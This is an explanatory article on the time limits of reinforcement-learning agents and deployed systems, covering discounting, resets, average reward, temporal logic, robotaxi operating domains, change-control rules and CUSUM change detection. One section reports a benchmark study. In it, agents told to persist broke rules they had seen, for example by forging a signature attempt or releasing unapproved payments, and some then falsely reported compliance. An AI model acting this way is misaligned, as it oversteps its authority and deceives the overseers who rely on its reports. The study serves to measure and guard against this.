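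Two methods can help agents learn with long horizons. Naik and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which turns the values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 into 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In a queueing problem, their algorithm worked as well with γ very close to 1 as with smaller values. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found that this method helped with large discount factors. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggested starting with a short horizon and lengthening it during training. But with either method, an agent that has trained for six simulated months has never seen what an order does to the shop a year later, whatever its discount factor.

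### When a clock stops the task

Training usually consists of *episodes*, bounded trials that each end with a *reset* to a prepared starting state. An episode can end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over, or because it reached a time limit set by the developer. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms often treat the two kinds of ending as the same.

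Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 for each step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. If it could go on hopping for ever, its state would be worth 1/(1−0.99) = 100. After each step, a bootstrapping algorithm adjusts its estimate for the old state towards a target y, which it calculates from the reward r and the estimated value of the new state s′:

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has really ended}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

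When a time limit stops a robot that is still hopping, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the cut-off as a fall, it records 1 instead. The same posture is then valued at 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, and the network learns a value in between. With one cut-off every 300 steps, spread evenly over the robot's postures, the estimate would settle at about 75.

The remedy depends on whether the task itself has a deadline. When it does, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input. In their example game, staying put gives no reward and jumping gives a reward of 1, but the jump leads into a trap with a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can learn only if it knows how much time is left. In a simulation limited to 300 steps, a one-legged robot with this input learned to dive forward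 just before the end. It covered a little more ground but would have fallen over immediately afterwards.

A shop agent trained on 30-day trials has a similar opportunity. An order placed on the last evening costs money, but the goods arrive after the trial has ended, so the agent makes the most profit by ordering nothing that evening. If the operator then uses the agent in a real shop and restarts the countdown every month, the shelves will be bare at the start of each month.

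For a job without a deadline, Pardo and colleagues keep the training clock but use the second line of the formula whenever the clock ends the episode. A robot trained this way in 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The planning horizon can therefore be much longer than the training episodes. But this result depends on the later steps resembling the earlier ones. A simulated leg does not wear out, so the robot meets nothing at step 900,000 that it could not have met in the first 200.

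Language-model agents often receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. When they do, the cap on turns affects the horizon more than γ does. Xi and colleagues capped their shopping agents at ten turns, so nothing that would have happened after the tenth turn could affect the agents' training.

### What a reset hides

Handling the time limit correctly does not help if the reset removes a harmful effect before the agent experiences it. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a robot that finishes each task slightly faster by putting more strain on its motors. The wear in one episode is negligible, and the next episode starts with new motors, so training rewards the faster movement. In use, the robot keeps the same motors and the wear adds up. The shop has the same problem with debt. If the supplier's bill falls due after 40 days and every trial lasts 30, an agent that buys on credit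 never pays for anything. Using an estimated value at the cut-off will not correct this, because no episode has included a payment to base the estimate on.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can also refill resources, undo the agent's changes to its surroundings, and rescue it from a bad position. They add that a reset the agent cannot observe may make a stable world look inconsistent, for instance when a resource it has used up reappears. Developers accept this because learning without resets is much harder, as a later section explains.

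Resets also hide small risks of a permanent loss. Suppose the shop makes £100 an evening, and the agent can make it £105 by disputing invoices, with a 0.1% chance each evening that the supplier closes the account for good. If every evening is a separate episode, disputing earns almost £4.90 more on average, since losing the account costs only that evening's takings. A real shop that disputed invoices for 300 evenings would have a 26% chance of losing the account. Its expected total would be about £27,200, compared with £30,000 without the disputes.

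A developer can reduce these problems by making episodes longer or by starting some of them with worn motors and unpaid bills. This works for the consequences the developer knows about.

### Average reward

A designer can avoid choosing a horizon by maximising the average reward per step over an unlimited future:

$$g=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\right]$$

An evening in the tenth year now counts as much as this one, but a loss that happens only once has no effect on the long-run average. A single loss of £1,000 lowers the average over T evenings by £1,000/T, which is £10 an evening over 100 evenings, 10p over 10,000, and zero in the limit. The effect of a single £1 million loss also shrinks to zero, but it takes more evenings to become negligible.

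The quantity ṽ in the earlier formula does reflect such a loss, so an algorithm can use it to choose between two policies with the same average. It would still accept any one-time loss for a higher average. The criterion would favour spending £1,000 to raise profits by a penny an evening, although the owner would wait 274 years to get the money back.

A permanent loss, by contrast, lowers the average. If the supplier closes the account and profits fall from £100 an evening to nothing, the average also falls from £100 to nothing. The criterion gives irreversible harm of this kind its full weight, provided the agent knows which actions cause it, but learning which actions do so is difficult. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) contains a very simple case of an irreversible choice, with one starting state and two end states that the agent can never leave. One end state gives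 a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other gives 0. An agent that does not know which action leads to which state has to try one, and if it chooses wrongly, it cannot use what it has learned.

Theorists usually exclude such cases by assumption, commonly by requiring the decision process to be *weakly communicating*. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines this as a process with one group of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and in which the agent eventually leaves all remaining states for good, whatever it does. The condition allows early states that the agent never revisits, but it rules out traps. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022), this is the broadest class of processes in which an agent learning from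 one continuous stream of experience can be guaranteed to find the best average reward. Current work such as *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the assumption.

Lehman and colleagues object that average-reward methods often assume *ergodicity*, a stricter condition that also makes every failure recoverable. Their objection applies to the weaker condition too. In the shop, the weaker condition means assuming that a supplier will always reopen an account and that the agent will never kill a customer by mislabelling a product containing nuts. An agent can learn about traps in a simulator, where a reset lets it out, but only about the traps the developer put there.

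### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Some requirements are easier to state as rules than as rewards. *Linear temporal logic*, which engineers first used to check that computer systems behave correctly, has operators for statements about a whole run:

- "Always" (G): spending always stays within the weekly budget.
- "Eventually" (F): the supplier eventually refunds a missing case.
- "Until" (U): the agent orders nothing from a new supplier until the owner has approved the prices. The operator also requires the approval to come at some point.

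Each run satisfies or violates the formula, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Nobody has to choose a discount factor or decide how many pounds a missed refund is worth. But whether a run satisfies the formula can depend on an unlimited future. No finite record can show that a refund will never come, or that spending will always stay within the budget.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that this makes learning with guarantees impossible in general. A guarantee here means that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, after a number of trials that depends only on quantities given to the algorithm, such as the number of states and actions. The proof compares two environments that differ only in the effects of one very rare event.

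In a shop version, the agent has an open refund claim and can pursue it each evening by web form or by email. Almost every attempt has no effect. In environment 1, the form has a small probability p of producing the refund, and an email has the same probability of making the supplier reject the claim for good. In environment 2, the effects are swapped. The objective is that the refund eventually arrives. Because the agent has unlimited evenings, it will succeed with probability 1 if it always uses the right method, however small p is, but it will never succeed if it always uses the wrong one.

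Until the agent has seen a refund or a rejection, it cannot tell the two environments apart. The chance of seeing either in N attempts is at most 1 − (1−p)^N. If p is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give a chance of about 1%, and in the other 99% of cases the agent can only guess. To keep the chance of failure below δ in both environments, it needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

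attempts. For δ = 10%, that is about 1,600 attempts if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the designer does not know p, no number chosen in advance is enough. Resets do not solve the problem, because the proof covers algorithms that can try any action in any state as often as they like. Yang and colleagues prove that a formula in this logic is learnable with guarantees if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it.

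This is a worst-case result and does not mean that agents usually fail at such tasks. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms reliably found the right action given enough samples, though the number they needed rose steeply as p fell. The result does mean that successful training, however long, cannot prove that the policy is close to the best one. This matters for long deployments because they give rare events more time to occur.

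Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, improve on this without contradicting it. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k and gathers enough data to give a guarantee if that is true. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the assumption is true from stage 20 onwards. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. That stage depends on quantities nobody knows in advance, so the operator cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it. The proof also requires the transition probabilities to stay the same.

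### What the workarounds give up

Yang and colleagues group the ways round their result by the requirement that each one relaxes. The shop examples here are added for illustration.

| Workaround | In the shop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A finite deadline | The refund must arrive within 30 evenings | A refund on the 31st evening counts as a failure, and a rule that spending must stay within budget for 30 evenings permits overspending on the 31st |
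| Discounting | A refund after k evenings is worth γ^k | A quick result can outweigh a more certain one |
| Knowledge of the environment | The designer states that no relevant event has a chance below 1 in 10,000 an evening | The guarantee is void if the designer is wrong |
| A best-effort guarantee | The algorithm reports how far its policy may be from the best | The reported gap may be 100%, which tells the owner nothing |

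Many practical methods use some form of finite deadline. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that *reward machines*, small automata that let rewards depend on what has happened so far, can express only finite-horizon properties.

Discounting changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent can claim a refund in two ways. The quick method has a 60% chance of producing the refund tomorrow and otherwise ends the claim, while the slow method is certain to produce it in 100 days. If the goal is to get the refund eventually, the slow method is better. With γ = 0.99, the quick method is worth 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59 and the slow one 0.99^100 = 0.37, so the agent chooses the quick one. A larger γ would correct this case but not every case. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no translation of goals of this kind into discounted rewards preserves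 even near-optimal policies.

Discounting makes the objective learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that an objective is learnable with guarantees if, for any margin of error, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the score by more than that margin. Discounted rewards have this property. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100, and everything after step 459 can add at most 1 to it, so an algorithm can treat the task as if it ended there. The same property also makes the agent nearly indifferent to what happens later, because a disaster after step 459 can lower the score by at most 1% of the maximum.

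### Whether reinforcement learning is blind to time

Lehman and colleagues call reinforcement learning "time-blind" for four reasons. It assumes that the world stays fixed. Its discount factor sets a horizon beyond which consequences have no effect. It treats episodes as separate from one another, and it trains on data without regard to when the agent collected them.

The claim about the horizon is true of the standard objective but too broad for the whole field. Average-reward and temporal-logic objectives have no horizon, and an objective with a deadline can count every step before it equally. However, guarantees for these alternatives require either assumptions about the environment or a limit on how much of the future matters. For temporal logic, this limit would apply to any learner, because it comes from what can be learned from finite data.

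Lehman and colleagues present evolution as a process that manages risk without a fixed time horizon, but even in evolution, a long record of survival may not protect a lineage from a danger it has not met. Trilobites, one of their examples, lived successfully for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators helped drive them to extinction. Evolution copes with such dangers by maintaining many lineages and losing most of them, whereas the owner of one shop has no others left if it fails.

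The claim about episodes is partly out of date, because the hopping robot shows that handling time limits correctly can produce behaviour that lasts thousands of times longer than any training episode. Harmful effects that a reset erases are a more serious problem, and no change to the formula for the return will reveal them.

The strongest part of the argument is its criticism of the assumption that the world doesn't change, because none of the alternative objectives removes that assumption. The average-reward formula takes a limit over an infinite future in which the transition probabilities stay fixed. A longer horizon makes an agent depend more on the assumption, since it has to predict next December's sales from this year's customers and supplier. A reasonable defence of discounting is that the agent's model becomes less likely to match the world as time passes, so distant profits that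 depend on the model should count for less. This defence does not extend to debts or injuries, which remain when the model goes out of date.

The point about undated data also largely holds. Many algorithms train on batches that mix recent and much older experience, and Lehman and colleagues observe that agents rarely receive the time as an input. The remaining-time input that Pardo and colleagues use indicates how much of an episode is left, but not what year it is. A developer could add the date. Weekdays and months would then help, because they recur, but an agent trained on records up to 2025 has no experience of what a date in 2026 implies. Lehman and colleagues suggest training language models on data in the order people produced it, so that the models would have to cope with a changing world during training. A language-model agent can already read today's date in its input, but if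 all its training attempts ended within 30 turns, it has never received a reward that depended on something it did a month earlier.

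## How operators limit where and how long a system runs

An agent that never learned to consider next month's bills may still be safe to leave alone for a month if its owner limits what it can do. A payment card that declines anything over £400 will stop a £4,000 order regardless of what the agent has learned. Companies that run driverless taxis have developed such limits further than most, starting with limits on the conditions in which a car may drive.

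### The operational design domain

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016, defines the terms used for driving automation. An *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function", according to the 2018 edition, as quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). The conditions can include weather, area, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. A car can still make a mistake inside its domain, because the definition concerns what the designers built the system for. The international standard *Road Vehicles* adds a hierarchy of attributes that developers use to describe a domain in a set format. Only a car at level 5, the top of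 the J3016 scale, would have an unlimited domain.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) confines its driverless taxis to marked areas of Northern and Southern California. Within those areas, the domain covers every type of road a taxi can reach, from freeways to driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, in any rain or fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road, and Waymo may set narrower limits at certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features. The main restriction is therefore geographic, and inside the mapped areas a car can meet almost anything a Californian driver can, including situations nobody at the company has anticipated.

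### What happens when a car leaves its domain

Safety guidance from the University of York divides the problem into operating safely within defined conditions, detecting when those conditions no longer hold, and reaching a safe state. A Waymo taxi on a road where snow has begun to settle would go through roughly the following sequence.

1. The car monitors the condition. Its sensors and software estimate how much snow is on the road, which requires someone to have turned "widespread" into a measurement, such as the share of the surface that is white.
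2. The estimate crosses the limit.
3. The car starts its *fallback*, the safe action for when its operating conditions no longer hold. It aims for a *minimal risk condition*, which California's rules define as a low-risk state for a car whose driving system has failed or whose human driver has not responded to a request to take over. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the car chooses a place to pull over from its map, the free kerb space and the road users nearby, as it does for an ordinary drop-off.
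4. People take over what the car cannot do. Remote staff look through its cameras and send information or suggestions, though the car normally still does the driving. In rare cases, they can move it a very short distance at very low speed, for instance off a freeway lane onto the shoulder. A roadside team or a tow truck collects a car that cannot continue, and staff can send the passenger another taxi.

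The fourth step works only while enough people are free to help. Stopping may be safe for one car, but it can block a city if hundreds of cars do it together, as a power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. In other kinds of work, even a single stop may be unsafe. The shop agent, for example, has to fall back on an action, such as repeating last week's order for the essentials.

Monitoring is also imperfect. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a program that checks whether a car is inside its domain often relies on the same error-prone vision systems as the driving software. Developers have to train it on examples of all the ways of leaving the domain, then choose how sensitive to make it. Suppose a fleet provides a million rides a month and one ride in a thousand leaves the domain. A detector that catches 99% of those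 rides, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, misses 10 departures a month and stops 9,990 cars for no reason. If the developers cut false alarms to 0.1% and the detector then catches only 95% of departures, it stops 999 cars unnecessarily but misses 50 departures. (The rates are invented, but Waymo's advice letter does report more than a million rides a month.)

### Why an unlisted condition has no monitor

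A monitor compares a measurement with a limit, and someone has to choose both. A car on a dry road inside the mapped area passes every check for snow and location, even if the vehicle ahead is a type that did not exist when the developers collected their data. The National Academies warn that systems in open worlds encounter new things like this even inside their operating domain.

Developers can add a general detector for unfamiliar inputs, but they cannot properly test it, because examples of something new usually end up in the training data. The National Academies conclude that such a detector is valid only if the training data varied in all the ways that future novelties will, which nobody can check before deployment.

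If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can also slow down for a better look and leave a wide margin, even if nobody has listed that object in advance. Operators can get some of the same protection by monitoring results as well as causes, much as the agent that counts bags does. Comparing the shelves with the orders each week can also reveal a dishonest driver or a broken till. But this check finds a problem only after it has done some damage, and only if the damage affects something the owner counts.

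### Six kinds of time limit

At least six separate things limit how long a deployed system can run, so a single number can't describe it. What happens when someone forgets about a limit depends on which limit it is.

- The *training cut-off* is the date at which the model's training data end. It limits what the model knows, and nothing stops when the date recedes into the past.
- The *run budget* caps what one run may use, in steps, tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), money or hours. It applies whether or not the work is finished.
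- The *stopping rule* ends a run because of what has happened, such as a confirmed order or the third identical error. The verifier that Shkolnikov describes keeps the agent from certifying its own work.
- A *permission that expires*, such as a password or spending authority valid for 28 days, stops the agent unless someone renews it.
- A *scheduled review* is a date on which a person looks at the work. If that person forgets, the agent carries on.
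- A *revalidation date* is the deadline for testing the system again on current cases. It addresses the possibility that the original test results no longer apply.

If nobody acts, an expiring permission stops the agent, while a missed review leaves it running, even if both were due on the same day. An operator who worries most about an agent doing harm should prefer permissions that expire, while one who worries most about an interruption may prefer reviews. The interval matters in both cases. A hidden fault that starts at a random moment lasts, on average, half the time between reviews. If an agent places an order every evening, that means three or four bad orders with weekly reviews and about fifteen with monthly ones.

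### A temporal specification for the shop

The table gives a complete temporal scope for the shop agent, with invented but plausible numbers. It includes the planning horizon, which the training objective largely determines.

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training cut-off | The model's data end in January 2026 | Nothing stops. The harness supplies today's date, the tax rates and the supplier's terms every evening |
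| Planning horizon | Sales and bills over the next 56 days | Later consequences have no effect on the order |
| Deployment duration | Monday 2 November 2026 to Sunday 31 January 2027 | The harness starts no more runs |
| Run budget | One run an evening, from 21:00 to 22:30, with at most 150 steps, 400,000 tokens and £400 of goods | The harness ends the run, or the card declines the payment |
| Stopping rule | The supplier's confirmation matches the basket, or the same error occurs three times | The run ends. After an error, the fallback starts |
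| Expiring permission | The card works for 28 days at a time | The card declines every payment until the owner renews it |
| Scheduled review | Every Monday, the owner compares deliveries and invoices with the shelves | If the owner skips it, the agent continues |
| Revalidation | By 14 December, and before any change of model, supplier or till software, a developer tests the agent on the latest 40 evenings | Without a pass, the agent may only draft orders |
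| Fallback | Repeat the last order of milk and bread, and text the owner | After three evenings in a row, the agent stops |

This is more careful than many small businesses would manage, but it leaves gaps. On 20 January the supplier offers a display fridge that is free for 60 days, then £90 a month for two years, or £2,160 in total. The agent accepts because cold drinks sell better. There is no charge yet for the card to decline, the first payment falls outside the 56-day horizon, and the agent will have stopped running seven weeks before that payment is due. The table limits when the agent acts but not how long its commitments last.

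In the other case, the owner goes into hospital on 20 December. The card's second 28-day period ends on 27 December, and nobody renews it. The next evening the payment fails three times and the fallback starts. But the fallback is also an order that needs the card, so it fails too. The agent texts the owner, who is not well enough to read the message, and the shop has no milk for New Year. Each limit is sensible by itself, but the permission, the review and the fallback all depend on the owner.

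The owner could ban long commitments and name a deputy. Those repairs are easy to write once someone has thought of the two cases.

### What happens when the harness tells an agent to keep going

Some operators instead tell agents not to stop until the work is done. These instructions help with agents that give up early or stop after writing a plan. They can also weaken other limits, because an agent may be unable to finish without breaking a rule.

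*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 97 simulated office tasks at seven invented organisations. In each task, an ordinary request conflicts with a rule the user has no authority to lift. For example, a payment has only one of the two signatures it needs, or another team's job is using the computer the agent needs. The people who could give approval are away, and the agent cannot contact them. The only acceptable outcome is for the agent to do what the rule allows, stop and report.

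The researchers varied where the agent learned of the rule. In one version it appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another the user stated it in the request. They also ran every task with and without persistence, which consisted of standing instructions to complete the work, a sentence telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and up to six automatic messages, each labeled as not coming from the user, that sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. A program checked the logs and the system's final state to determine whether the agent had broken the rule.

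The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, for five of the 12 models and for the average of all 12.

| Model | Rule in document, no persistence | Rule in document, persistence | Rule from user, no persistence | Rule from user, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
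| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 32.2 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Persistence raised the violation rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. The position of the rule mattered more than persistence, and the choice of model mattered most. GLM 5.3 had a low violation rate but took the same action in 94% of runs where no rule forbade it, so a general tendency to avoid acting does not explain its low rate.

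The agents had seldom overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In one run, a research grant lacked a signature. Gemma 4 12B tried to sign in someone else's name, but the tool refused, so the model stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second automatic message, it noted that one option was reserved for payments that a bank had returned, then used that option to release the money anyway. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the same model obeyed it through all six messages.

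Lee and colleagues also tried sending only the label, without the sentence telling the agent to continue. Violations then differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons, so an extra turn does little harm by itself. Half of the additional violations under persistence came before any automatic message, so the opening instructions appear to be a cause too.

These rates do not predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues built every task around a conflict. They used one harness and no proprietary models, and they did not test models whose training had made them persistent. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because each pair of runs used the same model and task.

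For the shop, the results support limits enforced outside the agent. In a fifth of the violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the agent had assumed that the tool would block anything forbidden. The card does block large payments, but no tool stops the agent from ignoring the handbook's rule about checking sell-by dates. Where no tool can enforce a rule, the owner should at least repeat it in the instruction. A run budget also limits how long the agent can keep looking for a way round an obstacle. With persistence, the median run used 41 tool calls instead of 22 and more than three times as many input tokens.

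The Monday review should rely on invoices and deliveries rather than the agent's account. In 60 of the 178 violations that occurred only under persistence, the agent ended by falsely reporting that it had followed the rules.

### Changes approved in advance

A system that runs for years will need changes, and regulators have to decide which ones require a new approval. In California, before a taxi operator's area can expand, the manufacturer must submit an amended application to the Department of Motor Vehicles and have it approved, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). This review is manageable for a new city, but it would be slow for a program that its developers retrain every month.

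The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical software an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol.

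Suppose a program looks for eye disease in photographs from one model of camera. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a second camera and release the new version if it still finds at least 90% of cases in a fresh set of test images. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. A plan can cover both manual and automatic updates, and it can allow versions to differ between hospitals. It cannot cover a new intended use, such as looking for brain tumours. Any change the plan does not describe is subject to the usual rules, which may require a new submission.

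The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, which include recruitment software but not software that orders snacks. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Article 72 also requires providers to carry out *post-market monitoring*, collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies.

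These duties do not yet apply. *The National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, also require manufacturers to make a safety case before release and to monitor and report on their vehicles in service.

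Approval in advance lets a system keep up with drift that its makers expect. A plan can cover a new camera or a gradually ageing patient population, and the tests prevent a bad update from reaching users. But the manufacturer has to describe the change before it happens, so a plan, like a list of monitored conditions, cannot cover changes that its writers did not foresee.

A provider might try to get around this by describing a method instead of particular changes, such as monthly retraining on recent data followed by a fixed test. But the fixed test can become outdated. If the shop agent's test used evenings from before the supplier halved the size of a case, an updated agent that correctly ordered twice as many cases would fail, and the outdated version would pass. Someone would have to notice that the right answers had changed and replace the test, and the new test would need approval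 if the approved plan did not allow for the replacement.

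## What data can and cannot reveal about a change

How soon anyone can notice that the right answers have changed depends on how much evidence their observations contain. This limit applies equally to a large neural network, a spreadsheet and a shopkeeper with a notebook.

### How a cumulative-sum test works

Suppose the shop agent monitors how much customers spend per sale. The average has been £6, with a standard deviation of £4, and the owner wants to know if the average rises to £8, half a standard deviation higher. One £8 sale is only weak evidence of a rise, because such sales were already common. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence from many sales. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the test to Page's work on quality control in manufacturing. The test has four steps.

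1. Write down the old distribution, f₀, and the new one, f₁. Here both are bell curves with a standard deviation of £4, centred on £6 and £8.
2. Score each sale x by ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the sale is more likely under the new distribution. For a sale z standard deviations above £6, the score is 0.5z − 0.125. A £10 sale scores +0.375, a £6 sale −0.125 and a £4 sale −0.375.
3. Add the score to a running total W, but never let the total fall below zero:

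$$W_{n+1}=\max\left(0,\;W_n+\ln\frac{f_1(x_{n+1})}{f_0(x_{n+1})}\right)$$

4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

If the first three sales are £10, £6 and £4, the total goes from 0 to 0.375, then to 0.25, then back to 0. Before the change the average score is −0.125, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change the average is +0.125 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, 10,000 ordinary sales would bring the total to about −1,250, and it would take another 10,000 sales after the change to get back to zero.

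A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. A threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, keeps false alarms at least 10,000 sales apart on average. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that when the observations are independent and both distributions are known, no other test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case than CUSUM.

### How long detection takes

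The average score per observation after the change is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old one:

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\mathbb{E}_{f_1}\left[\ln\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two bell curves with equal standard deviations, whose averages differ by d standard deviations, it is d²/2. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is approximately

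$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula this way. The test has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, and each observation after the change supplies D units on average. In the shop, D is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln γ is about 9.21, so detection takes about 9.21/0.125, or 74 observations.

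The time it takes to collect 74 observations depends on how often they arrive. The table compares a shop that makes one sale a minute with one that places one supplier order a week and monitors, for example, the cost of each delivery.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Observations needed | One sale a minute | One supplier order a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 minutes | 5 weeks |
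| 1 | 18 | 18 minutes | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 74 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 1 year 5 months |
| 0.1 | 1,842 | 31 hours of trading | 35 years |

Halving the size of a shift makes the delay in detecting it four times as long. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot 500 observations on either side of a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, and the change cannot be seen by eye.

These settings don't suit the weekly shop, because 10,000 orders take 192 years. It could accept a false alarm every 100 orders, or about every two years. At that rate the simple formula overestimates the delay, because it omits a correction that matters most when false alarms are common. Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a related test show the same pattern. At their loosest setting, the theory gave a delay of 10.3 observations and the simulation gave 6.9, while at the strictest the theory gave 30.2 and the simulation 27.6. For the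 half-standard-deviation shift, a more exact calculation gives a delay of about 49 observations instead of 74 at one false alarm per 10,000, and about 15 at one per 100, so the weekly shop would still wait more than three months.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 observations to the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. This helps an agent that monitors 1,000 products at once. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations of each product, it would get a false alarm about every ten rounds.

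Some changes can be detected with very little data. If the agent counts the bags in each delivery, the first case containing 12 shows that cases no longer all hold 24. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* aims to detect when a language model starts to make things up, and estimates D at about 3.5 per token from the signals it monitors. At that rate, a detector limited to one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would still detect the change within about three tokens.

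A real agent rarely knows f₁ in advance, and a CUSUM test tuned to one change can miss a different one. In the shop's test, the average score per sale is positive only if spending has risen by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, or £1. If spending rises by 80p, the total keeps drifting back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. A fall in spending makes an alarm even less likely, so the agent needs another test for falls. Sales are also not independent. One hot afternoon can produce fifty unusual sales in a row, which the test would count as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

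### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

If the old and new observations have the same distribution, D is zero and the formula gives no finite delay. This happens when the inputs keep the same distribution but their meaning changes, and the agent never sees the outcomes.

Suppose the supplier puts a sticker marked A or B on every crate of yoghurt. A has always meant that the crate must go on the shelf today, and B that it will keep for a week. Half the crates are marked A and half B. On 1 March a new firm takes over the depot and may have swapped the meanings. The agent uses each crate's sticker to decide what to do with it, and nobody tells the agent which yoghurt went off.

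The agent sees an even mixture of As and Bs whether or not there was a swap, so its decisions follow the same pattern in both cases. If it applies the old meaning to 95% of crates, it gets 5% of all crates wrong without a swap and 95% wrong with one. For any rule, including a random one, these two error rates add up to 100%. The higher of the two is therefore at least 50%, which the agent can achieve by tossing a coin. Seeing another million stickers or using a larger network would not lower that minimum.

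Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove results of this type for a learner that has old examples with answers and new inputs without them. Their proofs cover cases that look much easier than the stickers. In one, points lie at equal intervals along a line. The old data are every other point, all with the answer 0, and the new data are the points in between, all with the answer 1. No point changes its answer, so this is covariate shift. As the points get closer together, the old and new inputs also cover the line in almost the same way. A simple rule can fit either set perfectly, but the rule that fits the old points gets nearly all the new ones wrong.

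Ben-David and colleagues show that a learner may fail to adapt to new inputs even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Success is not guaranteed even if the old and new inputs are similar, or if they may differ but one simple rule works well on both. A guarantee requires either stronger assumptions or some correct answers from after the change. They accept that adaptation often works in practice, and their theorems concern only what a learner can guarantee.

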